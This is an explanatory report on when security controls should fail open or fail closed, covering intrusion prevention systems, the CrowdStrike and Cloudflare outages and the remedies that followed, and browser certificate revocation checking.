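Administrators also turn inspection off to troubleshoot. When an application stops working, the quickest way to check whether the IPS is the cause is to take it out of the path. The post by htarra on Cisco's forum recommends bypass mode both for diagnosis and as protection against failure. If an administrator forgets to turn inspection back on, traffic passes uninspected, as it does when a fail-open IPS crashes, but there is no fault for a watchdog to detect.

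### False alarms and detection-only mode

A company that worries about blocking legitimate traffic can go further than failing open and run the IPS in detection-only mode, which raises alerts but blocks nothing. Even traffic that the IPS flags then gets through, and if the IPS fails, traffic passes uninspected.

False alarms are hard to eliminate because the IPS has to interpret traffic between many kinds of machine. In NIST's example, an organisation has 10 types of web server and 50 types of browser, and each of the 500 pairings may behave slightly differently. An unusual but harmless exchange can look like an attack. NIST therefore advises companies to start with only a few sensors and with blocking disabled.

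In the example, leaving blocking off permanently costs the company up to $1 million a year from intrusions that blocking would have prevented, minus whatever it saves by responding quickly to alerts. Leaving it off makes sense only if false alarms in blocking mode would do more than $1 million of damage, equal to 10 hours of complete outage.

Most products let administrators choose the response for each type of alert, so a company can enforce only the most reliable rules. If those rules provided 80% of the benefit and almost never blocked legitimate traffic, the company would give up $200,000 a year and avoid most of the disruption.

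### How common failing open is

No published survey appears to count how many companies set their IPS to fail open. Several surveys cover the related question of whether companies let the device block traffic at all, and companies often don't or do so only partly.

*Not Your Fathers IPS* (2013) reports on a survey by SANS, a security training organisation, that received 439 responses. About 80% of respondents used at least some automatic blocking, but only 11% let the IPS do this across all their traffic, and 28% limited it to events they could block with high confidence. Hewlett-Packard, which sold an IPS at the time, sponsored the survey.

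The market research firm Infonetics asked companies whether they ran their IPS inline, and TahawulTech published the results by vendor. Among TippingPoint customers, 91% did, compared with 70% of Cisco's, 67% of IBM's and McAfee's, and about 55% of Sourcefire's. Companies that decided against running it inline mentioned reliability, throughput, delay and false alarms. Many that did run it inline set some of its filters only to raise an alert. A company that keeps its IPS out of the traffic path doesn't have to choose between failing open and failing closed, but it gives up most of its ability to block.

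Companies also worried about false positives from newer products. A Ponemon Institute survey for the network equipment maker Juniper found that they often ran next-generation firewalls and web application firewalls in monitor-only mode for this reason. The concern seemed to affect most installations.

The University of Washington had more trouble with the reliability of its TippingPoint equipment than with its accuracy. Morton (2008), who directed the university's network systems, reported on a university mailing list that the equipment produced few if any false positives. It had suffered a few device failures and throughput problems, but these had all been resolved.

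These surveys show that many companies value uninterrupted traffic over blocking. Those companies are likely to set their IPS to fail open, but the surveys do not measure whether they do. A company that blocks only the clearest attacks might still want its IPS to fail closed.

Manuals and default settings provide more direct evidence, but it is mixed. Cisco passes traffic by default when Snort restarts, whereas Stormshield ships its firewalls with bypass off. At least half a dozen manufacturers sell bypass equipment, so there is clearly demand for failing open, though most of that equipment can block traffic too. Defaults are also weak evidence about companies that change them. Together, this evidence shows at most that failing open is a normal, well-supported choice.

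### What the rules require

The strictest general rule is SC-7(18), "Fail Secure", in the US government's catalogue of controls, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Under this rule, the failure of a boundary device must not let outside information in or allow unauthorised releases of information. An IPS that passes all traffic in both directions when it fails could violate both parts.

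The rule, SC-7(18), applies to fewer systems than its wording suggests. NIST groups systems by how much harm a security failure would do and gives each group a baseline, which is a starting list of controls. myctrl.tools lists SC-7(18) only in the baseline for high-impact systems. Agencies can choose whether to add it to lower-impact systems, and most private companies don't have to follow it. A company with a separate firewall could also argue that an IPS behind it can be allowed to fail open, because the firewall still protects the boundary.

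The Defense Department also requires intrusion prevention systems to fail secure if they fail during start-up or shutdown (reproduced in ATO Pathways' *SRG-NET-000235*). It rates a violation as medium severity.

NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) is more permissive in its advice on buying these devices. It recommends inline sensors that recognise when they have too much traffic and either pass certain types of traffic without full analysis or drop low-priority traffic. The first option is a limited form of failing open. The guide also recommends products that resist failure under attack, which would lower p in the example whichever setting the company chose. The guide is old but has not been replaced, because NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finalising it.

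NIST lets operators of industrial equipment choose the failure mode. Its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) covers computers that control physical processes, such as those in power stations and factories. The guide extends SC-7(18), a control named "Fail Secure", to moderate-impact systems, but in the accompanying note, NIST tells the organisation to select "an appropriate failure mode (e.g., permit or block all communications)". An operator can therefore apply the control and still let all traffic through. According to NIST, industrial systems differ from other computer systems in that operators can choose how the physical part fails, and this choice may greatly affect the damage.

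The international standard for industrial control systems, IEC 62443, has a requirement named "fail close". Part 3-3 defines security requirements for whole systems and the levels of capability they can reach, as Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* explains. Under its fail-close requirement, a system must be able to block all communication across its boundary when the protection there fails, without interfering with safety functions. Part 4-2 has a matching requirement for individual network devices. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-5*, a compliance table from an open-source project for industrial Linux, lists "Fail close" as needing a hardware solution, whereas denying traffic by default needs only support from applications. Both parts of the standard concern what equipment can do, so a plant may buy a firewall that can fail closed and still set it to fail open.

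### Factories and hospitals

A factory may set its IPS to fail open to prevent physical harm. Suppose a chemical plant has an IPS between its control room and the equipment that cools a reactor. If the IPS fails closed, the operators can no longer see the temperature or send commands. NIST warns that a loss of communication can lead to an unacceptable "loss of view or control" or to a safety event, and recommends alternative communication paths for high-impact systems. It similarly warns that a valve that fails closed may interfere with cooling. Losing the link for an hour may endanger people immediately, which is worse than the small added risk of an attack from going that long without inspection.

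Hospitals can make a similar argument. If a failed IPS cuts the laboratory off from the wards, doctors have to wait for urgent test results. Patients would be harmed by either the outage or the theft of their records, so a hospital that fails open is not simply shifting its own risk onto others. Most patients would presumably accept a few hours of extra risk to their records to get prompt treatment.

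The argument for failing open weakens if an intruder can cause the same physical harm as an outage. The factory in the table had a break-even point of 200% because an intrusion cost it only $2 million. If an intruder could wreck equipment worth $100 million, the break-even point would fall to 4%. In a hospital, malware spreading through the network could stop the laboratory for weeks rather than hours.

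The right setting therefore depends on the link. The connection between the control room and the reactor may need to stay open, but the connection between the plant and the head office usually carries production reports and orders, which can wait. If the IPS on the office link fails closed, the control room can still run the plant. NIST asks operators of industrial systems at every impact level to decide in advance how to respond to failures and to record their reasons in writing. The record should cover human safety and the environment as well as the equipment.

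### Where failing closed is the better choice

The best argument for failing closed is that the theft of records can't be undone, whereas an outage ends when someone repairs the device, and much of the delayed business can then go ahead. A company can budget for a few hours of downtime each year, but a single intrusion may be large enough to ruin it, and comparing average losses hides that risk.

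Failing closed also means that an attacker who crashes the device can disrupt the company but can't use the crash to get in. NIST's catalogue of controls includes a principle of continuous protection, under which a system should never leave data unprotected, including during start-up, failure and shutdown. NIST reasons that nobody can give assurances about a system whose protection has gaps. A company whose device fails open for 4 hours a year cannot tell its customers that it inspects all traffic.

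Failing open also lets a company put off both repairing a failed device and buying a spare. If the device failed closed, the cost of each outage would be a reason to buy one. Failing closed is much easier to justify for a company that already has a spare. In the table, the backup IPS cuts the hours of failure from 4 to 0.4, which lowers the break-even point from 20% to 2%.

These arguments are strongest where the data is valuable, attackers are capable and users can wait, as is often the case on military networks and on links that administrators use to manage other machines. They are weakest where the attacker wants to cause an outage, or where lives depend on the connection.

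The company in the example may have some links that should fail open and others that should fail closed. Its web shop loses $100,000 for every hour offline and can reasonably fail open. Suppose the company also has an internal link to a database of customer records, which a few employees use for reports. An hour's outage there costs $2,000, and a theft would cost $20 million. With 4 hours of failure a year, the break-even point is a 0.04% yearly chance of a successful attack, or one attack in 2,500 years. That link should fail closed, provided that the company counts its customers' losses as well as its own.

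## The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages and what the companies changed

An operator can choose between failing open and failing closed only for failures that someone has foreseen. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, crashed millions of Windows computers. In November and December 2025, two faulty changes at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many of the world's websites, caused sites to show error pages. The security components involved stopped the services they protected because their programmers had not planned for these errors, not because anyone had deliberately set them to fail closed.

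### The update that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each computer that looks for signs of attack and can block them. Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows can close an ordinary program that tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access and keep running, but it halts the whole computer when kernel code makes the same mistake.

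According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company updated its sensors in two ways. New versions of the sensor software went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, the company sent data files containing patterns of suspicious behaviour. These files went through an automated check and then straight to customers, who could not delay them in the same way.

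One of the data files caused the crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a miscount:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor version with a new template for detecting attacks that abuse the messages programs on a computer send each other. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. In March and April, the company released four sets of patterns based on the template. All of them accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read it.
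3. On 19 July, the company released two more sets, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The automated check approved it because the check also assumed that there would be 21 inputs.
4. The next time Windows notified the sensor of such a message, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20. It read memory past the end of the list, and Windows halted.

CrowdStrike had designed the part of the sensor that reads these files to cope with faulty content. But that part did not check that a field existed before reading it, and ordinary error handling cannot catch this kind of memory fault in the kernel.

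CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Channel Dive lists airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services among the victims, and puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

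### Why people had to repair the machines by hand

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that already had it kept crashing. The sensor's driver loads early in Windows startup to catch malware that also starts early, so an affected computer could crash again before it downloaded the corrected file.

CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a workaround for machines that could not stay online. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* explains that someone had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the most basic parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file. At 15 minutes per machine, fixing all 8.5 million this way would have taken more than 2 million hours. By the evening of 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows sensors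 online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

A relay can carry traffic around a failed IPS. Falcon had no equivalent, because the failed component was part of the machine it protected.

### Changes at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike corrected the miscount and, on 25 July, added the missing check to the code that reads the fields. It also began testing each new set of patterns in that code instead of relying on the automated check. These changes prevent the same crash and probably some similar ones.

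CrowdStrike now releases data files in stages, as it already did with software, to limit the damage from faults that testing misses. A file goes first to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, or rings. Engineers watch each ring for crashes and false alarms before releasing the file to the next. SecurityWeek reports that Adam Meyers, a vice president at the company, described this system to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives.

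CrowdStrike also gave customers control over when their machines receive new data. According to its *One Year Later* (2025), customers can set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or "pin" a machine to a particular version of the data. Pinning protects a machine from the next bad file but also keeps it from receiving the latest attack patterns.

CrowdStrike's sensor can now detect that a computer is crashing repeatedly and automatically move it into safe mode. This would have removed much of the manual recovery work in 2024. Safe mode normally does not load most third-party drivers, so a computer that recovers this way probably has less protection until someone restores the sensor.

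### Moving security software out of the Windows kernel

In response, Microsoft said it would require security companies to release updates gradually. It also built a Windows feature, Quick Machine Recovery, that lets administrators send repairs to computers that cannot start properly.

The larger project is the Windows endpoint security platform, a set of interfaces that let security products observe and block activity without running their own code in the kernel. Microsoft discussed the idea with security companies in September 2024, and Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview for July 2025. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026).

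Few customers can have benefited yet. Microsoft expects products from Bitdefender and Sophos to support the platform by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike's Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. The move out of the kernel is also only partial. Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, writes that eight vendors will rely far less on kernel drivers, but does not say they will abandon them. CrowdStrike plans to use the platform to "augment" its protection in the kernel, and argued in 2025 that kernel access "remains critical". A fault in Falcon's kernel driver could therefore still crash a computer, and for now customers depend mainly on better testing and staged releases to prevent such crashes.

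Security companies have reasons to stay in the kernel. Before the platform's release, Windows expert Pavel Yosifovich told Cybersecurity Dive that a kernel driver can stop a malicious program before it does anything, whereas software outside the kernel can detect the program only after it has started. An inline device differs from a passive tap in a similar way. Microsoft's new interfaces are meant to let products outside the kernel block activity as well as observe it.

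Tampering is harder to solve because software outside the kernel has roughly the same powers as the malware it is meant to stop, which gives the malware a better chance of shutting it down. If a security product outside the kernel crashes by accident, Windows can keep running and restart it. But unless Windows blocks activity in the meantime, the computer goes without that product's checks until the product restarts. The redesign would then have turned a fail-closed control into a fail-open one, though perhaps only for a few seconds.

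### Cloudflare on 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors. A visitor's request goes to Cloudflare's proxy, the software that checks it for attacks and then fetches the page. The proxy is in effect an inline security device that thousands of organisations share.

Bot Management, one part of the proxy, scores each request to estimate whether a person or an automated program sent it. A machine-learning model computes the scores using the request traits listed in a "feature file". Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new bots.

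Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explains what went wrong with the file in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file retrieved a table's columns without specifying a database. After the change, it also returned the table's columns from a second database, so the file contained many duplicates.

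To save time, the proxy reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features. It normally used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200. Prince says the file doubled in size, which does not quite fit these figures, since doubling 60 gives only 120. Either the file already had more entries than the model used, or it more than doubled.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older proxy to a newer one, called FL2. FL2's code assumed that the file would always load, so when loading failed, the program crashed and visitors received an error page. The older proxy kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, the value that Cloudflare uses when Bot Management has not run. Whether the older proxy failed open or closed depended on each customer's rules. Actual scores start at 1, and low scores mark likely bots, so a customer who blocked all requests scoring below 30 would have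 turned away every visitor, while a customer with no rules about bots would have noticed nothing.

The outage began at 11:20 and engineers restored most traffic at 14:30, after 3 hours and 10 minutes. All systems were back to normal at 17:06. Prince gives no percentage for the traffic lost, but says that it was the first outage since 2019 to stop most of Cloudflare's core traffic. (In a later account, Cloudflare gave the duration as about 2 hours and 10 minutes, without explaining the difference.)

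Engineers took a long time to find the cause partly because the network kept recovering. They were updating the database in stages, so some of the files produced every five minutes were good and others were bad. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence, and the team suspected an attack. Engineers eventually fixed the problem by stopping production of new files, distributing an earlier one that was known to work, and restarting the proxy.

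Cloudflare Access, which checks people's identity before letting them into a company's internal applications, failed closed. New logins ended in an error page, so nobody got in without authentication, but people who had already logged in could continue. Cloudflare's email filter kept working but caught less spam because it lost one source of data on suspicious senders.

During the outage, Cloudflare's Turnstile, a test that distinguishes people from bots, failed to load. Cloudflare used Turnstile on its own dashboard's login page, so many customers could not log in to change their settings. Some companies found other ways to route traffic around Cloudflare, and Krebs on Security (2025) later published questions for them to consider, including who had approved the emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to reverse them. Staff who route traffic around a failed Cloudflare proxy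 are manually making the system fail open, and they do so in a hurry and perhaps without recording the change.

### Cloudflare on 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare caused a second outage while responding to a serious vulnerability that researchers had disclosed in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's web application firewall, which examines the content of requests, stored up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection. To protect as many customers as possible, the company wanted to raise this limit to 1 megabyte, the default in a widely used framework based on React.

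Engineers introduced the larger limit gradually. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle it. No customer depended on the tool, so they turned it off with a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. The command reached every server within seconds.

Nobody had used the kill switch before on this type of rule, which runs a second set of rules and collects the results. The older proxy correctly skipped the second set but then tried to read results that did not exist, and the error stopped it from answering the request. FL2's replacement code, written in a different programming language, did not have the bug.

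Cloudflare (2025) reports that the outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. It affected customers who used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served, and nearly every request to their sites returned an error.

After the November outage, Prince listed "more global kill switches" among the planned improvements. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends them, because every system eventually behaves unexpectedly and operators then need ways to change it while it runs. But a kill switch is also code, and emergency code runs less often than the code it controls, which can hide bugs like the one behind the December outage that had gone unnoticed for years.

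### The Code Orange plan

On 19 December, Cloudflare published a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small". A Code Orange takes priority over all other work at the company, which had declared one only once before. Cloudflare released new software in stages, beginning with its own employees' traffic followed by free customers, and automatically reversed a release that caused trouble. *Code Orange* (2025) identifies the same weakness behind both outages: changes to configuration (the data and settings that the software reads) skipped these stages and reached 90% of servers within seconds.

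CrowdStrike had made the same distinction between software and data. In all three outages, engineers released a change they did not regard as new software faster than they would have released new software, and it crashed existing software. They released such changes quickly because attackers change their methods quickly and a late update may miss them.

The plan had three parts:

- Staged configuration: Cloudflare would release configuration changes gradually and monitor their effects, as it did with software.
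- Failure modes: its teams would review what each product does when another component fails or supplies bad data.
- Emergency access: staff would get better ways to reach the tools they need during an outage. In both incidents, the company's own security systems had kept engineers out of tools they needed for the repair.

Cloudflare aimed to finish the work by the end of March 2026. Its completion report, *Code Orange*, published on 1 May, said the work had ended in April. The company had built Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes in stages, watches for problems and automatically reverses bad changes. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly, so some still do.

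Cloudflare decided that a product that cannot read a new configuration should keep using the last one that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If no working configuration is available, the product should fail open or closed, depending on whether Cloudflare thinks reduced functionality is better than no service. Bot Management, for example, would keep using its old feature file or, if it had none, let traffic through.

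Cloudflare also created backup ways for staff to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them on 7 April. These backups deliberately bypass the company's own access controls, but unlike with an ordinary fail-open setting, a person with permission has to invoke them. Each additional person with that permission gives an attacker another account to steal.

There is still little evidence of how well the plan works. On 26 November 2026, Cloudflare's dashboard and the interfaces that customers' software uses to change settings had a partial outage. outages.live's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues* (2026) relays the company's statement that the problem did not affect stored web content or security features on its network. The plan was meant to contain faults in this way, but this fault may have been unrelated to a bad configuration file. The absence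 of another outage like the one in November 2025 is also weak evidence, because Cloudflare had previously gone more than six years without one under its old procedures.

### Which remedies keep the check running

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each combined several remedies, and only some of them keep the security check in place:

| Component and situation | Remedy | Does the check continue? |
|---|---|---|
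| CrowdStrike, new data file | Release in rings | Yes, with older patterns on machines that are waiting |
| CrowdStrike, repeated crashes | Start the computer in safe mode | Probably only in part |
| Cloudflare, new configuration | Staged release and automatic reversal | Yes |
| Cloudflare Bot Management, unreadable new file | Use the last working file | Yes, with slightly older data |
| Cloudflare Bot Management, no working file | Let traffic through | No |

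Staged release limits how many machines a fault can reach. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped there, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But if engineers watched that first 1% for an hour before continuing, the other 99% would get every good update an hour late, including updates against attacks already under way. For a file that changes every five minutes, an hour's wait would leave most of the network 12 versions behind. A crash usually shows up within seconds, so a short wait catches the worst faults, but a gradual rise in false alarms takes longer to detect.

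Keeping the last working configuration does less harm when the new one is visibly broken. In November, if the proxy had rejected the oversized feature file and kept an earlier one, which would have been only minutes old, the model would have kept scoring requests almost as well as before. An attacker also gains less by forcing a failure this way, because blocking or corrupting updates leaves the old rules in place, and the attacker still has to find an attack that they miss. The same would hold for an AI chip control that receives its rules remotely. But old rules become less useful over time while traffic continues to flow normally, so the operator needs an alarm that reports their age.

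An automatic fallback to the last working configuration would not have been triggered in December, because the new setting was a valid command that exposed a bug in the proxy. CrowdStrike's file had also passed its automated check. A system cannot automatically reject a harmful change that passes its checks, so the change has to be tried on a few machines first. This kind of staged release would probably have caught both faults, since each caused errors almost at once.

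Letting traffic through when a check fails is still useful as a last resort, and it gives up less protection when engineers apply it more narrowly. In Cloudflare's December outage, the step that failed only collected results from test rules. A proxy that ignored the missing results and applied all its other rules would have kept customers' sites running with no loss of protection. Skipping the whole firewall would have left 28% of Cloudflare's traffic without firewall inspection for 25 minutes, in a week when attackers were looking for sites with the React vulnerability.

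### Whether customers can choose to fail closed

CrowdStrike's new settings let customers decide when data files arrive. They do not determine whether a computer keeps running if the sensor fails.

Cloudflare came closer to offering that choice, saying in its account of the December outage that some services would "likely" let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. Its completion report does not list this option among the finished work, and describes Cloudflare's own product teams as making the decision.

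This could matter a good deal to some Bot Management customers. An online shop may prefer a few hours of unwanted bots to a few hours without sales, while a bank facing automated password guessing on its login page might prefer to close the page. The bank could block requests with low scores, but during a failure that rule works only if unscored requests get a low score, such as the zero they got on the older proxy in November. In the Code Orange plan, Cloudflare suggested letting such traffic pass "with a passable classification". If that means a score high enough to pass, the bank's rule would admit every request, and the score would not show that the check had failed. If Cloudflare instead kept the zero for unscored requests, the bank could block them and the shop could make an exception to accept them.

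## Certificate revocation checks in browsers and the attacker who causes the failure

The faults at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare were accidents. A web browser's check for revoked certificates can also fail by accident, but an attacker can cause the failure deliberately. For years, most browsers went ahead with the connection in both cases.

### How a browser checks a certificate

When a customer opens a bank's website, the bank's server sends the browser a certificate, which links the bank's domain name to a public key. The server also proves that it holds the matching private key, which only the bank should have. The browser trusts the certificate because a company called a certificate authority (CA) has signed it.

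A thief who copies a bank's private key can impersonate the bank until its certificate expires. That used to take a year or two, according to *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog, ImperialViolet. In 2025 the maximum certificate lifetime was 398 days, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Rather than wait, the bank asks the certificate authority (CA) to revoke the certificate. CAs also revoke certificates they issued by mistake.

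The CA then has to tell browsers. It can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of serial numbers, but Chung, Lok and colleagues point out in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* that such lists can reach 76 megabytes. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser instead sends one certificate's serial number to the CA's server and gets back a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown".

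### Soft-fail

A browser refuses to connect if a revocation check reports that the site's certificate has been revoked. The major browsers used to connect anyway when the check got no answer. Engineers call this soft-fail, and it is a form of failing open. Under hard-fail, the browser fails closed by refusing to connect unless it gets an answer.

Browser makers had good reasons for soft-fail. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) gives the example of a captive portal, the login page on hotel or airport Wi-Fi. The login page is often a secure site with its own certificate, but the network blocks all other traffic, including the OCSP query, until the guest signs in. Under hard-fail, the guest could never sign in. CAs' servers also break down, and hard-fail would take offline every site that relied on a broken server.

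Measurements from 2018 suggest that hard-fail would often have blocked users from sites. Chung and colleagues queried 536 OCSP servers every hour for four months from six places around the world. At every location, at least one server failed to respond each hour, and more than a third of the servers had at least one outage. On 25 April, a two-hour fault at the CA Comodo affected about 163,000 popular sites for users in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul. With hard-fail, many of those users could not have opened the sites.

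### Langley's argument

Soft-fail copes well with random breakdowns. Langley argued in the 2012 post that it is useless against the attack that revocation is meant to stop. Suppose the thief has the bank's private key, and the CA has revoked the certificate:

1. To impersonate the bank, the thief must control part of the network between the customer and the bank, such as the Wi-Fi in a café.
2. The customer's browser connects to the thief's machine, which presents the bank's real certificate and proves that it holds the key.
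3. The browser sends an OCSP query to the CA. The query also travels over the café's Wi-Fi, so the thief can discard it.
4. The browser receives no answer and connects.

Langley compares soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". If checks fail at random 2% of the time, they still stop 98% of attacks. If the attacker can block the response to the check, every check fails during an attack and no attacks are stopped. Attacks make up a tiny part of all connections, so the overall failure rate stays at about 2% in both cases, and a browser maker who measured only that rate would think the check worked well.

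GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* argues that Langley overstated his case, because not every attacker can block the check. Ralph Holz similarly wrote in a mailing-list exchange that OCSP would still work unless the attacker could suppress traffic right at the victim's gateway. Langley (2012), in *State of SSL-brokenness*, replied that it is hard to imagine an attacker who can intercept the traffic to a website but not the OCSP query. The best candidate is someone close to a bank's server and far from the customer. But Langley points out that an attacker in that position can get CAs to issue new certificates for the bank's domain, so they don't need the revoked one.

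Soft-fail therefore has only a small benefit, against attackers who are not in a position to block the check. A successful OCSP check also took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and showed the CA which sites people visited. For these reasons, Google planned to turn off online checks in Chrome for most certificates.

### Must-staple certificates

Another way to repair the check was OCSP stapling, in which the bank's server regularly obtains a signed answer from the CA and sends it to browsers along with the certificate. This saves time and protects privacy, but it doesn't stop the thief, whose machine can leave the answer out and make the browser fall back on soft-fail.

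Must-staple certificates contain a marker that requires the browser to refuse the connection if no valid answer comes with the certificate. The thief cannot remove the marker without invalidating the CA's signature. The thief could still send a "good" answer saved from before the revocation, but only until that answer expires. Chung and colleagues found 11 OCSP servers whose answers were valid for more than a month, and in one case for 1,251 days.

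Must-staple fails closed, but less abruptly than hard-fail. If the CA's server goes down, the bank's server can't renew its stored answer, but it can keep sending that answer until it expires. The bank's site keeps working during this grace period.

Few sites used must-staple. In April 2018, Chung and colleagues found it in 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates, and in only 100 of those belonging to the million most popular sites. Firefox was the only major browser that enforced it, so most visitors got no protection from it. The researchers also tested two web server programs, Apache and Nginx, and neither handled stapling correctly. A server could fail to send an answer even when one was available, so a site that used must-staple risked having Firefox turn its visitors away.

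Google did not want to enforce must-staple in Chrome either. In an online discussion titled *Feature request*, a Chrome developer wrote that the team's measurements showed it was "not quite ready for prime time". Let's Encrypt, the CA that had issued 97% of the must-staple certificates in the 2018 count, stopped issuing them in May 2025. In *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, Aas (2024) attributes this to the lack of browser support and the risk of downtime from popular web servers.

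### The server that did not answer

Soft-fail also needs a rule for deciding when a check has failed, as Apple found out in 2020. When a user opens an app, a Mac may use OCSP to check whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. On 12 November, while Apple was releasing a new version of macOS, its OCSP server stopped responding properly. For a few hours, apps would not open for users around the world, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Apple honour its promises on OCSP certificate checks?* (2021).

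Macs with no internet connection were unaffected. Daring Fireball (2020) explains that macOS skipped the check when offline but apparently had no provision for a reachable server that did not respond. *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) reports that the developer Jeff Johnson traced the fault and found that blocking the Mac's connection to the server fixed it. With the connection blocked, macOS treated the check as failed and opened the app.

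A short time limit would have prevented most of the harm. With a one-second limit, apps would have opened a second late. Choosing the limit involves the same trade-off as choosing the timeout for a heartbeat packet, because a very short limit makes the Mac skip checks that a slow server would have completed. But no time limit helps against an attacker, who can block the answer until the limit expires.

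Apple promised an encrypted protocol for the checks, better protection against server failure and an option to turn the checks off. It also began storing each result for 12 hours instead of 5 minutes, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022). A short outage now affects fewer apps, but a Mac may keep accepting a certificate for up to 12 hours after Apple revokes it. 9to5Mac reports that Apple delivered the encrypted protocol but deleted the promise of an opt-out from its support page. Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* still describes online checks and mentions no way to disable them.

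### Lists stored in the browser

Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because a CA that runs OCSP learns which sites people visit and a government could compel it to keep records. Google's CA delayed a similar step until 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time to stop relying on OCSP, according to *October 2025* (Google Trust Services, 2025).

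Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as lists, and browsers can collect such lists in advance. Chrome began doing so in 2012, delivering a list called a CRLSet through its normal updates. Google kept the list short by leaving out most revocations, and ImperialViolet (2014) describes its contents as "some high-value revocations". By Mozilla's count, a recent 600-kilobyte CRLSet held about 35,000 of 4 million revocations, or roughly 1%. Mozilla argues that nobody can reliably pick out the important revocations, because about half have no stated reason.

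Firefox's system, CRLite, covers all revoked certificates that appear in Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that CAs issue. Mozilla compresses the data with filters, which are compact tables that can test whether a certificate belongs to a set but produce some false matches. Because the logs list the existing certificates, Mozilla can work out in advance which valid ones the first filter would wrongly mark as revoked, and it adds another filter to correct those errors.

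With CRLite, Firefox updates its revocation data every 12 hours and downloads an average of 300 kilobytes a day, half the size of a CRLSet. The full set of CRLs, about 3,000 files, takes up 300 megabytes. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and, according to jschanck's *Enable CRLite on mobile*, for Android in Firefox 145. During the rollout, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

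### Why a local list removes most of the dilemma

Suppose the CA revokes the bank's certificate on Monday, and the customer's browser downloads the revocation by Tuesday evening. On Wednesday, the thief takes over the café's Wi-Fi. Blocking the CA and Mozilla doesn't help the thief, because the browser looks up the certificate in its own files. To succeed, the thief would have had to block the customer's updates continuously since Monday. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* makes the same point about a list that the browser downloaded earlier on a trusted network.

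Accidental failures also do less harm. If Mozilla's servers go down for two hours, the customer's data may be 14 hours old instead of 12, but the browser still checks every certificate.

| Method | The CA's or browser maker's server is down for two hours | An attacker with a revoked certificate blocks all queries |
|---|---|---|
| OCSP with soft-fail | Sites open without a check | The attack succeeds |
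| OCSP with hard-fail | Many sites do not open | The attack fails |
| Must-staple | Sites open if their stored answers are still valid | The attack fails, unless the attacker has an unexpired "good" answer |
| Local list | Sites open after a check against slightly older data | The attack fails if the revocation is already on the list |

The local list does well in both columns because the browser downloads it in advance and doesn't need the network when it checks a certificate. Cloudflare's rule of keeping the last working configuration has the same advantage. Both rely on old data until an update arrives, so the thief can use the stolen key until the browser's next update after the revocation.

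An attacker who runs the customer's only internet connection could also block updates for weeks. The browser would then need a rule for data that is too old, which brings back the choice between failing open and failing closed. But the data ages slowly and the browser can check its date, so it has time to warn the user before the rule applies.

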